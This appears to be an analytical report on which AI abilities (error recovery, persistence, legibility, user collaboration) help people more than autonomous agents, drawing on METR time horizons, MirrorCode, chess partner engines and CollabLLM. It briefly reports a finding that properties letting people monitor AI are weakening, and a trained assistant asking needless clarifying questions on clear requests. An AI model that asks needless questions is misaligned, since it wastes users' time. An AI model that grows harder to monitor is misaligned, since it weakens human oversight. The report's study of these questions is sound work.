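Checkability probably helps agents at least as much as people. An agent can write a proof, check it in Lean, read the error messages and try again all night. It can also build on an earlier theorem without knowing why it is true. A mathematician gains certainty from the same check but may still want an explanation. Work on proof checkers therefore advances autonomous capabilities too, although it also makes the results of autonomous work safer to use.

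Legible reasoning helps people more than agents. An agent benefits from written working only as far as it helps the agent reach the answer, and making that working clear to a weaker reader can lower the agent's score. Agents still get some benefit, because a small verifier model can use clear solutions to catch a larger model's mistakes. Clear write-ups can also help later models, as the 2023 notes did, but this benefit may take years to appear, and an experiment that scores a model just before and after its training would not capture it.

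A faithful account of a model's reasoning mainly helps whoever has to decide how much to rely on the model. The doctor in the first example would want to know that a passing remark had determined the recommendation. A model doesn't need such an account to score well on its answers, although an agent does need accurate records of what it has already done. Researchers can't assume that faithfulness will improve as models become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

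Most of the evidence that making a model's reasoning more readable can reduce its accuracy comes from small, old models solving school mathematics, and the size of the reduction depends heavily on the training method. A funder could reasonably support translators that make the solver's reasoning readable without changing the solver, if the project tests whether human readers catch more errors.

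## Persistence, self-monitoring, error recovery and unsupervised goal pursuit

When nobody checks a model's work, the model has to catch its own mistakes, keep to the goal and decide what to do next. Persistence, self-monitoring, error recovery and unsupervised goal pursuit mostly help a model working alone more than they help a user who makes every decision. The size of the difference depends on the length of the task and how researchers measure success, and people who hand over whole tasks benefit from all four abilities.

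### How small errors add up

If a coding agent makes an error on a share *e* of its steps, it gets all *n* steps of a task right with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>n</sup>. If it makes errors on 1% of steps, it finishes a 200-step task only 13% of the time.

The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk, that one error doesn't make later errors more likely, and that any uncorrected error ruins the task. None of these assumptions is exactly true. For example, a typo in a code comment doesn't ruin the task, and a bad design choice at the start can make every later step harder.

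If the agent learns to notice and repair 80% of its errors before they do harm, lasting errors fall from 1% of steps to 0.2%, and its success rate rises from 13% to 67%. An engineer who watches the work and catches 90% of the remaining errors would raise the original agent's success rate to 82% and the improved agent's to 96%. The improvement therefore adds 54 percentage points to the success rate when the agent works alone and 14 when an engineer watches.

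The table shows the same calculation for shorter and longer tasks. The last two columns give the spillover ratio, which is the solo gain divided by the assisted gain.

| Steps | Agent alone | Agent with engineer | Ratio in points | Ratio in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% → 96% | 98.0% → 99.6% | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 13% → 67% | 82% → 96% | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% → 14% | 37% → 82% | 0.3 | 4.0 |

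At 200 steps, the gains in log-odds are 2.6 for the agent alone and 1.7 with the engineer, so the asymmetry looks much smaller than it does in percentage points. Lasting errors per step fall by a factor of five in both cases, so that measure shows no asymmetry. At 1,000 steps, the gain in log-odds is still larger for the agent alone, but the gain in percentage points is larger with the engineer, because an agent working alone usually fails at that length even after the improvement.

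The calculation also assumes that the engineer catches 90% of the remaining errors before and after the improvement. But an agent will probably learn to repair obvious errors first and leave the subtle ones. If the engineer catches only 70% of those, the assisted success rate rises to 89% instead of 96%, a gain of 7 points instead of 14.

Success rates don't measure the engineer's time. Suppose it takes half a minute to check each step and ten minutes to fix each error. Supervising the original agent through 200 steps takes 118 minutes on average, and supervising the improved one takes 104. The saving is small because the engineer still has to check every step. Leaving the improved agent alone saves all of that time, but its success rate is then 67%. Better error recovery therefore gives people a reason to stop supervising.

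METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured a saving of this kind with people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot, and the two models differ in too many ways for it to show which abilities saved the time.

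### Keeping to the goal

During a task, an agent's memory is mostly the text it can read. After each action, the software around the model adds the result to that text, and the model reads it before choosing the next action. When the text grows too long, the software has to shorten it, often by replacing earlier material with a summary (developers call this compaction). A poor summary can leave out a condition the user set at the start or a repair the agent has already tried. Agents can also keep notes in files and consult them later.

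Cutting too much of the history hurts performance. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models tasks such as tracking several account balances through a series of transactions. With the full history, each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44. When the models were given only recent turns and a record of the current state, each doubling lowered it by 0.69. Mittal suggests that the models did worse because they could no longer use their earlier reasoning. The models, which include GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, are now old, and a carefully written summary might preserve more.

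Writing down its progress helps a model keep its place in a task. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found that a counter stayed accurate when the model wrote it out and read it back at every step, whereas an unwritten count in another study became inaccurate. But inserting blocks of extra text into the context harmed the counter far more than the model's handling of the current item. An agent can therefore do each step well and still lose track of where it is. This may partly explain why some analyses of benchmark scores found a separate agentic dimension.

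### Noticing and undoing mistakes

An agent has to notice that a step failed before it can repair the failure. Some failures produce an error message, but others don't, such as a search that keeps returning the same useless pages. Halfway through the research and coding tasks described earlier, agents' estimates of their eventual success were nearly uninformative. Judging whether the last few steps made any progress is easier and can be useful.

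*AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a small model's assessment of its own progress to decide when that model needed help. A large model planned the task, and the small model carried out most of the steps, recording at each one whether it was making progress. If it wasn't, the large model took over for a few steps, and for longer if the trouble continued.

| Method | Correct answers on web research questions | Speed compared with large model |
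|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 18.3% | 1.54 times |
| Random choice of model at each step | 22.3% | 1.12 times |
| Small model asks for help when stuck | 33.9% | 1.36 times |
| Large model only | 34.6% | 1 |

The small model judged its own progress well enough to recover nearly all of the large model's advantage. Some of the improvement may come from the large model's opening plan, which the random method may not have had. No person took part, so the experiment measured only the benefit to autonomous operation.

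Mistakes that an agent doesn't repair can cause more mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task in which a model repeatedly looked up numbers and added them to a running total. They varied the share of wrong answers in the model's history and measured its accuracy at the hundredth turn. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories full of their own mistakes.

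This effect, called self-conditioning, breaks the formula's assumption that errors are independent. Kees and Janus described the same effect in pretrained models, where a wrong answer becomes evidence that more wrong answers should follow. But Serval notes that the effect disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Today's leading agents normally do this, so self-conditioning may be a much smaller problem for them.

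Models are also worse at correcting their own mistakes than at correcting the same mistakes in someone else's work. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured this "self-correction blind spot" by placing identical errors either in the model's own output or in text from outside. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, which means roughly that the models missed almost two thirds of the errors in their own output that they could correct in text from outside.

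The models lacked the habit of correcting their own errors more than the ability to do so. On one set of mathematics problems, they produced 180% more words that signal a correction when an error came from outside than when it was their own. When Tsui inserted a word such as "But" or "However" after a model's mistake, the model often went on to correct it. A user can give a similar prompt by writing "But that can't be right", while an agent working overnight without a user needs either the habit or software that prompts it.

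Simply telling a model to check its work can introduce errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites research in which models that were given no new information changed right answers to wrong ones. It proposes having the model review the finished work in a fresh session, where the work looks like someone else's. A person can do this by pasting an answer into a new chat, and a developer can automate it in a few lines of code, so models' trouble reviewing their own work won't protect people from autonomous agents for long. Because of this trouble, a model may also be better at critiquing a user's draft than its own.

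After noticing a mistake, an agent has to get back to a state from which it can continue. This is fairly easy in software work, where an agent can restore an earlier version of a file and try something else, but some actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone. Kwa, West and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much more often than an old version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed. The newer models still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback.

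### Time horizons

The best-known measure of autonomous ability is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes humans. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

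METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can run. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand agents could do them at once. The measure favours work in which each discovery depends on earlier ones, such as debugging a complicated system, so results depend on persistence and error recovery as well as programming skill.

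Time horizons doubled about every seven months in Kwa and colleagues' original data, and rose from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the newer figure. The interval is wide because the agent had solved most of the tasks and few very long ones remained. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

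The human times are another source of error, because METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

Equal increases in the time a task takes people don't always represent equal increases in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as difficult for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

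The kind of work affects time horizons even more. METR (2026) reports that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. Ordinary office work is also less tidy than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a good reason not to treat a horizon as the length of job a company can safely hand over, although the projections aren't METR's own measurements.

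METR updated its tests in November 2026. The new version adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

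### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Researchers have tried to use time horizons to work out whether agents recover from their mistakes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant risk of failure fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. This is the step-error formula with human minutes in place of steps. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

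A constant risk of failure suggests that tasks have many parts, that failing any part fails the whole task, and that agents seldom recover. People seemed to do better than a constant risk would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant risk would give them about a 6% chance on six-hour tasks and 0.4% on twelve-hour ones. But they still succeeded more than 20% of the time on the longest tasks, possibly because they were better at correcting early failures.

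If an agent's risk of failure is constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times its 50% horizon, or about a third as long. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the predicted ratio is somewhat too high.

Ord later gave up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*s*)<sup>k</sup>). The scale *s* sets how long a task the agent can manage, and *k* sets whether the risk of failure falls during the task (*k* below 1), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises (*k* above 1). The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. Kwa and colleagues' 80% horizons correspond to values of *k* between about 0.6 and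 0.8.

A *k* below 1 could mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, which would be good evidence of error recovery. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of this shape can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also produce them.

Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour for some agent and half have a half-life of 16 hours. The agent succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks, so 27% of its attempts appear to fail in the first hour. Its success rate is 35.6% on eight-hour tasks and 34.0% on nine-hour tasks, so only about 4.5% of the surviving attempts appear to fail in the ninth hour. The hourly risk of failure appears to fall to a sixth of its original level, although it is constant within each task. This happens because the agent fails nearly all of the harder tasks by eight hours, so the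 remaining successes come mostly from the easier ones.

Zhao shows that repeated attempts can help. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, the agent should succeed twice in a row on a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once on a two-hour task. In the example, each happens 58% of the time. If two successes on the short task are more common than one on the long task, doubling the task's length lowers the success rate more than repeating the task does.

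Zhao found a rising risk of failure for all five leading models in METR's older data. The result is less clear in the newer data, where none of the ten leading models reliably showed a rise when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people. Even a clear rise could mean either that mistakes build up within a task or that longer tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest. The method also assumes that difficulty per minute doesn't change with task length, which METR's data can't confirm.

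Experiments that vary the length of one kind of task avoid much of this problem. Mittal ran such experiments and found that the step-error formula fit 28 of 36 combinations of model and task better than two other simple curves did. But the risk of an error often rose during long attempts. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and models that made an error seldom recovered. In the task closest to real agent work, a model had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links and 13% of the time with sixteen, where the formula predicts 76%.

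These were small experiments on artificial tasks, with models that didn't reason at length before acting. But they do show how to test recovery properly, by controlling the length of the task and observing what happens after an error. Researchers could go further by planting the same error in many otherwise identical attempts and counting how often the agent repairs it.

### Average success and reliability

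Two agents with the same 50% success rate can differ in ways that matter to anyone who relies on them. One might always solve half the tasks and never the rest, while the other might solve each task on half its attempts.

| | Always solves half the tasks | Solves each task half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds four times running | 50% | 6% |
| Succeeds at least once in four attempts | 50% | 94% |

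An agent whose results vary between attempts at the same task can keep trying without human help if an automatic test can recognise a correct result. An agent that consistently succeeds or fails at a given task gains nothing from retrying, but its consistency helps people learn which tasks to delegate and which to do themselves.

Real agents are between the two, but closer to the consistent one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao, citing Nguyen and Fithian, reports that across METR's data, all attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. Two independent attempts and a reliable test would raise the success rate of the improved agent in the first example from 67% to 89%, but a real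 agent would probably gain less.

Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of how long a task can be if an agent must succeed on it four times in a row. The 50% horizon for four successes was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one success. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally difficult and the risk of failure were constant. Agents are therefore more dependable on tasks they can do than their average success rate alone would suggest.

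Much useful work requires success 99% of the time, and nobody knows how long the tasks are that agents can complete that reliably (their 99% horizon). Ord notes that a Weibull curve fits the data about as well as the type of curve METR uses, but gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A company deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised has to measure the agent's reliability on the company's own work.

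### Weeks without supervision

METR's time horizons estimate what agents can do, mostly from tasks that take people less than a day. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, tests much longer projects directly. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can run the original program, read its documentation and see some of the tests. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, biology tools and cryptographic software.

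One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same. The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI considers nearly perfect but doesn't count as a full solution.

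Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that the best model had scored 56% by July 2026. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* identifies that model as Opus 4.7 and reports that every model failed the most complex tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released considerably stronger models, so 56% is a lower bound on what agents can score now.

Models may have seen the original programs in their training data. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation may still have raised the scores. According to Epoch AI, about a third of the tests were hidden, so agents couldn't pass by copying outputs from the visible tests into a table.

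A run of this length exercises all four abilities. The agent has to plan the program's structure itself and keep working after compaction has replaced the record of its early work with summaries. It can run the visible tests at any time to check whether a change made the program better or worse. This feedback makes MirrorCode a favourable setting for autonomous work. Few real projects come with an exact specification and thousands of tests.

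### Choosing subgoals when nothing checks them

An agent rebuilding a program can choose its next subgoal from the list of failing tests. In research, someone has to decide what would count as progress, and models have been weaker at this. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise.

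The gap seems to have lasted into the autumn. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

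An agent pursuing a goal alone also has to learn from its earlier attempts, because no user is there to tell it what went wrong. Epoch AI tested this ability by having models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game. As of July, it had seen little evidence that models improved with experience.

Better judgement about subgoals would also help people who ask a model for advice. A scientist can benefit from a good answer about which measurement to take next without needing the model to take it, choose another and continue for a week. The judgement probably helps human users and autonomous agents about equally, while the ability to act on it for long periods serves autonomous operation.

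### When delegation counts as assistance

The distinction between assistance and autonomous operation depends on who makes the decisions during the work, not on who benefits from the result. The strongest reason to doubt that these four abilities mainly serve autonomous agents is that people use such agents to get their own work done. An engineer who goes home while a model repairs a program, for example, benefits from the model's persistence. But the model makes the decisions during the repair, so this is still autonomous operation.

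Delegation counts as assistance when the person reads intermediate results and can change the course of the work before it is finished. By this definition, the overnight repair is autonomous operation. If the engineer instead hands over one function at a time, reads each and decides what comes next, the project is assisted, even though the model may work alone for ten minutes at a time. METR's trial with Fable 5 counts as assistance because it measured hours in which people were actively working. Anyone who compares assisted and solo scores should therefore report how often people made decisions. Otherwise, the same arrangement could be labeled assisted in one study and autonomous in another.

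The earlier example shows how easily a benefit to the user can become more unsupervised work by the agent. Suppose the engineer divides the 200-step project into pieces, checks each piece and sends back the failures. The original agent completes a 20-step piece correctly 82% of the time. After it learns to repair 80% of its errors, it completes a 100-step piece correctly at the same rate. If the engineer accepts an 82% success rate per piece, the number of pieces to check falls from ten to two. The engineer benefits by completing the same project with much less attention, but the agent also makes five times as many decisions between checks.

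A user who decides every step has little need for a model that persists or pursues goals unsupervised, and can restate the goal whenever the model drifts. Error recovery matters somewhat more. The user can discard a bad suggestion and ask for another, but saves time if the model suggests how to recover from the error.

Self-monitoring is the exception among the four because it also helps human users. When a model detects a problem in its own work, an agent can use that signal to try again, and a person can use it to decide what to check more closely. Even a doctor who reads every answer may have no other way of finding out that the model has contradicted itself or failed to find a source.

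## Choosing work that helps people more than agents

A project that a funder is considering often affects several of the eight abilities at once. Few projects come with a measured spillover ratio, so the funder has to estimate it. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that trained programs to be better partners. These suggest that a program can become a better partner while its solo strength stays about the same or falls, although many of the experiments used other programs in place of people.

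### Chess engines that suit weaker partners

Chess makes the comparison easy because an engine can play alone or as half of a team, and both results are scores from 0% to 100%. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) uses Leela, a superhuman engine, and Maia, a program that imitates human players. The version of Maia in the main experiments plays at a level better than only about a fifth of the players on a popular chess website.

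In one of their games, each team has a strong engine and a copy of Maia. A coin flip before every move decides which teammate makes it, and the two can't consult. If the strong engine sets up a winning position that depends on one precise follow-up, Maia may have to move next and miss it.

Hamade and colleagues built three strong partners that take this into account. The "attuned" engine is Leela with further training on games between mixed teams. The "expector" accounts for who might make the next two moves and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. The "tree" engine is Maia with search added, so it plans around the moves a weak player would make. Each engine played alongside Maia against a team of Leela and another Maia, and also played Leela one-on-one in ordinary chess.

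| Strong engine | Team score | Solo score against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Leela (evenly matched) | 50% | 50% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 0% |

All three partners beat Leela in the team game but lost badly when they played it alone. The last row shows that a weak engine isn't automatically a good partner for another weak engine.

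Only the attuned engine shows what training did to a single network. Its team score rose by 5 points and its solo score fell by 37.5, which gives a spillover ratio of −7.5. Another version learned only from Leela's moves in the mixed games, not from Maia's. It kept more of its strength, scoring 36.5% alone, but scored only 52% in the team game.

Part of the team gain came from exploiting the other side's weak player. An expector that considered only how to help its partner scored 57.0%, while one that considered only how to trap the opposing Maia scored 62.5%. Helping a partner therefore added about 7 points over Leela, compared with the full gain of 16.5.

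The benefit also depended on the partner's style. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a different engine weakened to about the same strength, the expector and the attuned engine both scored 44%, worse than Leela would have done. The expector did better with 23 programs that each imitated a particular human player. Its median score was 53.3%, and it reliably beat Leela when paired with 18 of them.

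None of these partners was a person. In a second game, called hand and brain, the strong engine names a type of piece and the weaker player chooses the move. Twenty-one club players later played that game with an AI teammate in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), but the teammate was an ordinary Maia. Nobody seems to have tested the specially built partners with people.

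### Rewarding the whole conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to language models. Developers usually reward each reply on its own, so a model that guesses what the user wants and writes a complete program tends to outscore one that asks a question first. *CollabLLM* instead rewarded each reply based on how well the conversation went afterward.

To score a reply, they had GPT-4o-mini play the user for the next two turns, repeated this three times, and averaged the results. Each simulated conversation received the score

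*R* = *S* − min(λ*T*, 1) + *J*.

*S* measures success at the task, such as whether the code works. *T* is the amount of text, λ sets the penalty for length, and *J* is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

In one example, a user asked for a function to split a text file into words. The original model also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested, and the final program failed. The trained model first asked about the user's preferences, and its final program passed. A judge that looked only at the immediate reply rated the original model's answer higher, whereas the new reward was higher for the trained model's question.

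Wu and colleagues trained several versions of Llama-3.1-8B this way. The table shows how one of them performed in conversations with simulated users, compared with the original model and the original model told to be proactive.

| Measure | Original | Told to be proactive | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the document the user wanted | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
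| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The researchers then had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. About 57% of its users gave their document one of the highest ratings, compared with 39% of the original model's users. People rated their own documents, and they may rate a document more highly after an enjoyable conversation.

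A spillover ratio can't be calculated from the study because Wu and colleagues did not report how well the model worked alone before and after training. The model's gain in mathematics could come from asking the simulated user better questions or from solving problems better.

Some of the change was also a greater tendency to ask for clarification, whether or not it was needed. On a set of questions about short stories, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. One participant complained that the assistant asked for information it already had.

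### What simulated users leave out

The closest thing to a replication had less favourable results for this recipe. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, followed the protocol of Wu's user study with a different model and a different reward. They trained copies of a small Qwen model, varying only the simulated user each copy was trained with. One simulated user was a language model told to role-play a person, and another was the same language model further trained on real people's messages to chatbots.

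In the study, 283 people did writing tasks with two unnamed assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played user, against original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with realistic user, against original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with realistic user, against role-played | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

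Practice with the role-played user, the kind that Wu and colleagues had used, produced no detectable benefit for people, even though the assistant's score with that simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The result doesn't refute *CollabLLM*, whose larger model and different reward may have mattered, but it makes a gain measured only with role-played users poor evidence of a benefit to people.

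In the same experiment, Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations, with other models checking each reply against a list of requirements. The assistant trained with the realistic user improved most in clarity, detail and cultural sensitivity, while its numerical accuracy and the correctness of its code did not change significantly. These results are consistent with a low spillover ratio, but a short reply to a user is a weak test of what a model can do alone over many steps. People's choices between replies also don't show that the replies helped them achieve more.

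Simulated users based on real messages are still far from perfect. Zhou and colleagues scored simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched real customers. The best scored 76.0, while groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. UserLM-8B, which was trained on real chat messages much as Suh's simulator was, scored only 62.0. Messages from open-ended chats may not teach a simulator to behave like an airline's customer, so a project needs data from the users it intends to help.

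The problem extends beyond customer service to coding and writing tasks, where *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users. It began to narrow the gap by combining pairs of simulators with complementary behavior.

A good user simulator could also help autonomous agents. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) recommends using simulated users to generate training data for agents, and suggests that an autonomous agent might run its own user simulator. The simulator used to train an assistant to work with people could therefore have a high spillover ratio even if the assistant has a low one.

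### The case for selective progress

These experiments show that a training method can favour performance with a partner over performance alone, but not that a funder can make a lasting difference by paying for it. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), by Lukas Finnveden, argues that some work on using AI to help people find out what is true can make a lasting difference.

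Finnveden separates understanding the world, which includes forecasting, policy analysis and philosophy, from building new technology, which includes coding, AI research and robotics. Finnveden gives four reasons why progress in one might not bring equal progress in the other. Building usually offers clearer feedback about what works, and it allows more precise mathematical models. It also divides more easily into specialised parts, while understanding depends on combining messy information from many fields. Political bias is also more of a problem for understanding.

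This distinction overlaps only partly with the one between assistance and autonomous operation. A model could forecast elections without a person involved, and an engineer could use a model's advice to build a robot. But the first reason is still relevant to the eight abilities. A coding agent can run tests thousands of times unattended, whereas a developer needs people's feedback to learn whether an explanation helped them. Training on whatever software can check will therefore favour autonomy unless someone pays for human feedback.

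Finnveden argues that to have a lasting effect, a project should work on a problem that more computing power won't solve by itself and that companies aren't already trying hard to solve. Making models better at long tasks doesn't qualify, because companies are already working hard on it. Finnveden's suggestions include experiments on which arguments lead people towards the truth and which mislead them. These are also more urgent than experiments on models alone, because researchers might later train a model only on old data and test its forecasts of events that have since happened, but they can't make people forget those events.

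The training experiments give the first test some support. More computing power helped once the researchers had the right data, but it didn't replace the data. Suh and colleagues found that a stronger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant. When simulators were trained on real messages, larger ones did help. The resulting assistant beat the original in 68% of comparisons with a 14-billion-parameter simulator and 75% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

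Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that bringing a valuable application forward by a few months can matter if this puts a protective tool in place before the danger it addresses, though it accepts that anyone is unlikely to gain decades. It suggests collecting specialised data, writing good tests, building software around existing models, persuading companies to devote computing power to the work, and removing obstacles to adoption such as a poor interface. A group can do most of this without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires many others to cooperate.

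The companion piece, Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), considers how such work could fail or backfire. Companies might do the same work soon afterwards, or a new generation of models might make it unnecessary. The work might also speed up AI in general. Forethought thinks this speedup is probably very small for a negotiation tool and larger for a tool that automates research, because methods for automating one field may carry over to others. It recommends work that the market neglects, or work that automation speeds up less because it depends on human participants.

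Forethought's later article *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that the scarce inputs will change as AI takes over more software development. Anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a sophisticated tool quickly, but people's trust and reliable ways to tell whether the tool is right will remain scarce. Forethought therefore advises collecting human judgements now. It also warns that training a model on what people find helpful could make it persuasive instead of accurate, and that people could come to rely on a tool before anyone notices. This warning applies to both user studies above, which measured what people liked.

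### The case against

Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, has asked whether judgement in fields with little data can improve without a general advance in AI. Developers can train a model on millions of programs with known results, but they have no comparable set of correct answers about ethics or the effects of a treaty thirty years from now. If better judgement on such questions comes only from better reasoning overall, work on it will also strengthen agents, and its spillover ratio will be close to 1.

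As a partial answer, Finnveden's post suggests that researchers could use forecasts over one to twelve months to test which kinds of reasoning work, because the results arrive soon. They could then apply the lessons that people can understand, such as how far to trust an argument from analogy, to longer forecasts. Finnveden also expects, though without full confidence, that models already have some understanding of these fields from pretraining, and that part of the work will be drawing it out.

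The Oxford trial supports the second point for medicine, since its participants missed much of what the models already knew. But drawing out a model's knowledge doesn't help where the model lacks judgement, as leading models did in METR's tests of open-ended research. Better judgement there would help both people and agents, so Dai's doubt is a good reason to expect high spillover from work on judgement. It is a much weaker objection to work on explanation.

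Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, objects more broadly, calling the decision between agents that replace workers and tools that assist them "a false choice". It argues that agents that fully replace human labour will be so useful that somebody will build them whatever anyone else decides. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job, but many still built nuclear weapons, which had no substitute. Mechanize expects AI to assist workers in the short run, but only because AI's abilities are still limited.

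In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago quotes this argument at length and disputes it. Drago points out that useful inventions don't always spread. People in ancient Mexico, for example, put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. Drago's better example is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported it before it was competitive, and it became cheaper as producers gained experience. Drago thinks AI that assists people could follow the same path, because it has more potential customers and companies can improve consumer products quickly. Skilled researchers are also scarce, so their choices about what to work on matter.

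Parts of Drago's case are out of date because they relied on the weakness of agents in 2025. By 2026, an agent had worked on a programming project for 19 days without help. Drago's proposals also include personal agents that complete tasks and trade information on their owners' behalf. These agents would keep more of the benefit with individuals, but they would operate autonomously and need the abilities that Mechanize wants to develop.

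Work on assistance can still be worthwhile even if Mechanize's argument is correct. The argument is about whether autonomous agents will eventually exist, while a funder has to decide what one more project would change. If companies will develop autonomy on the same schedule regardless, a project with a high spillover ratio adds little to it, and one with a low ratio still helps people. The argument does imply that paying for better explanations won't stop anyone from building agents, so that can't be a reason to fund them.

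### Ranking three proposals

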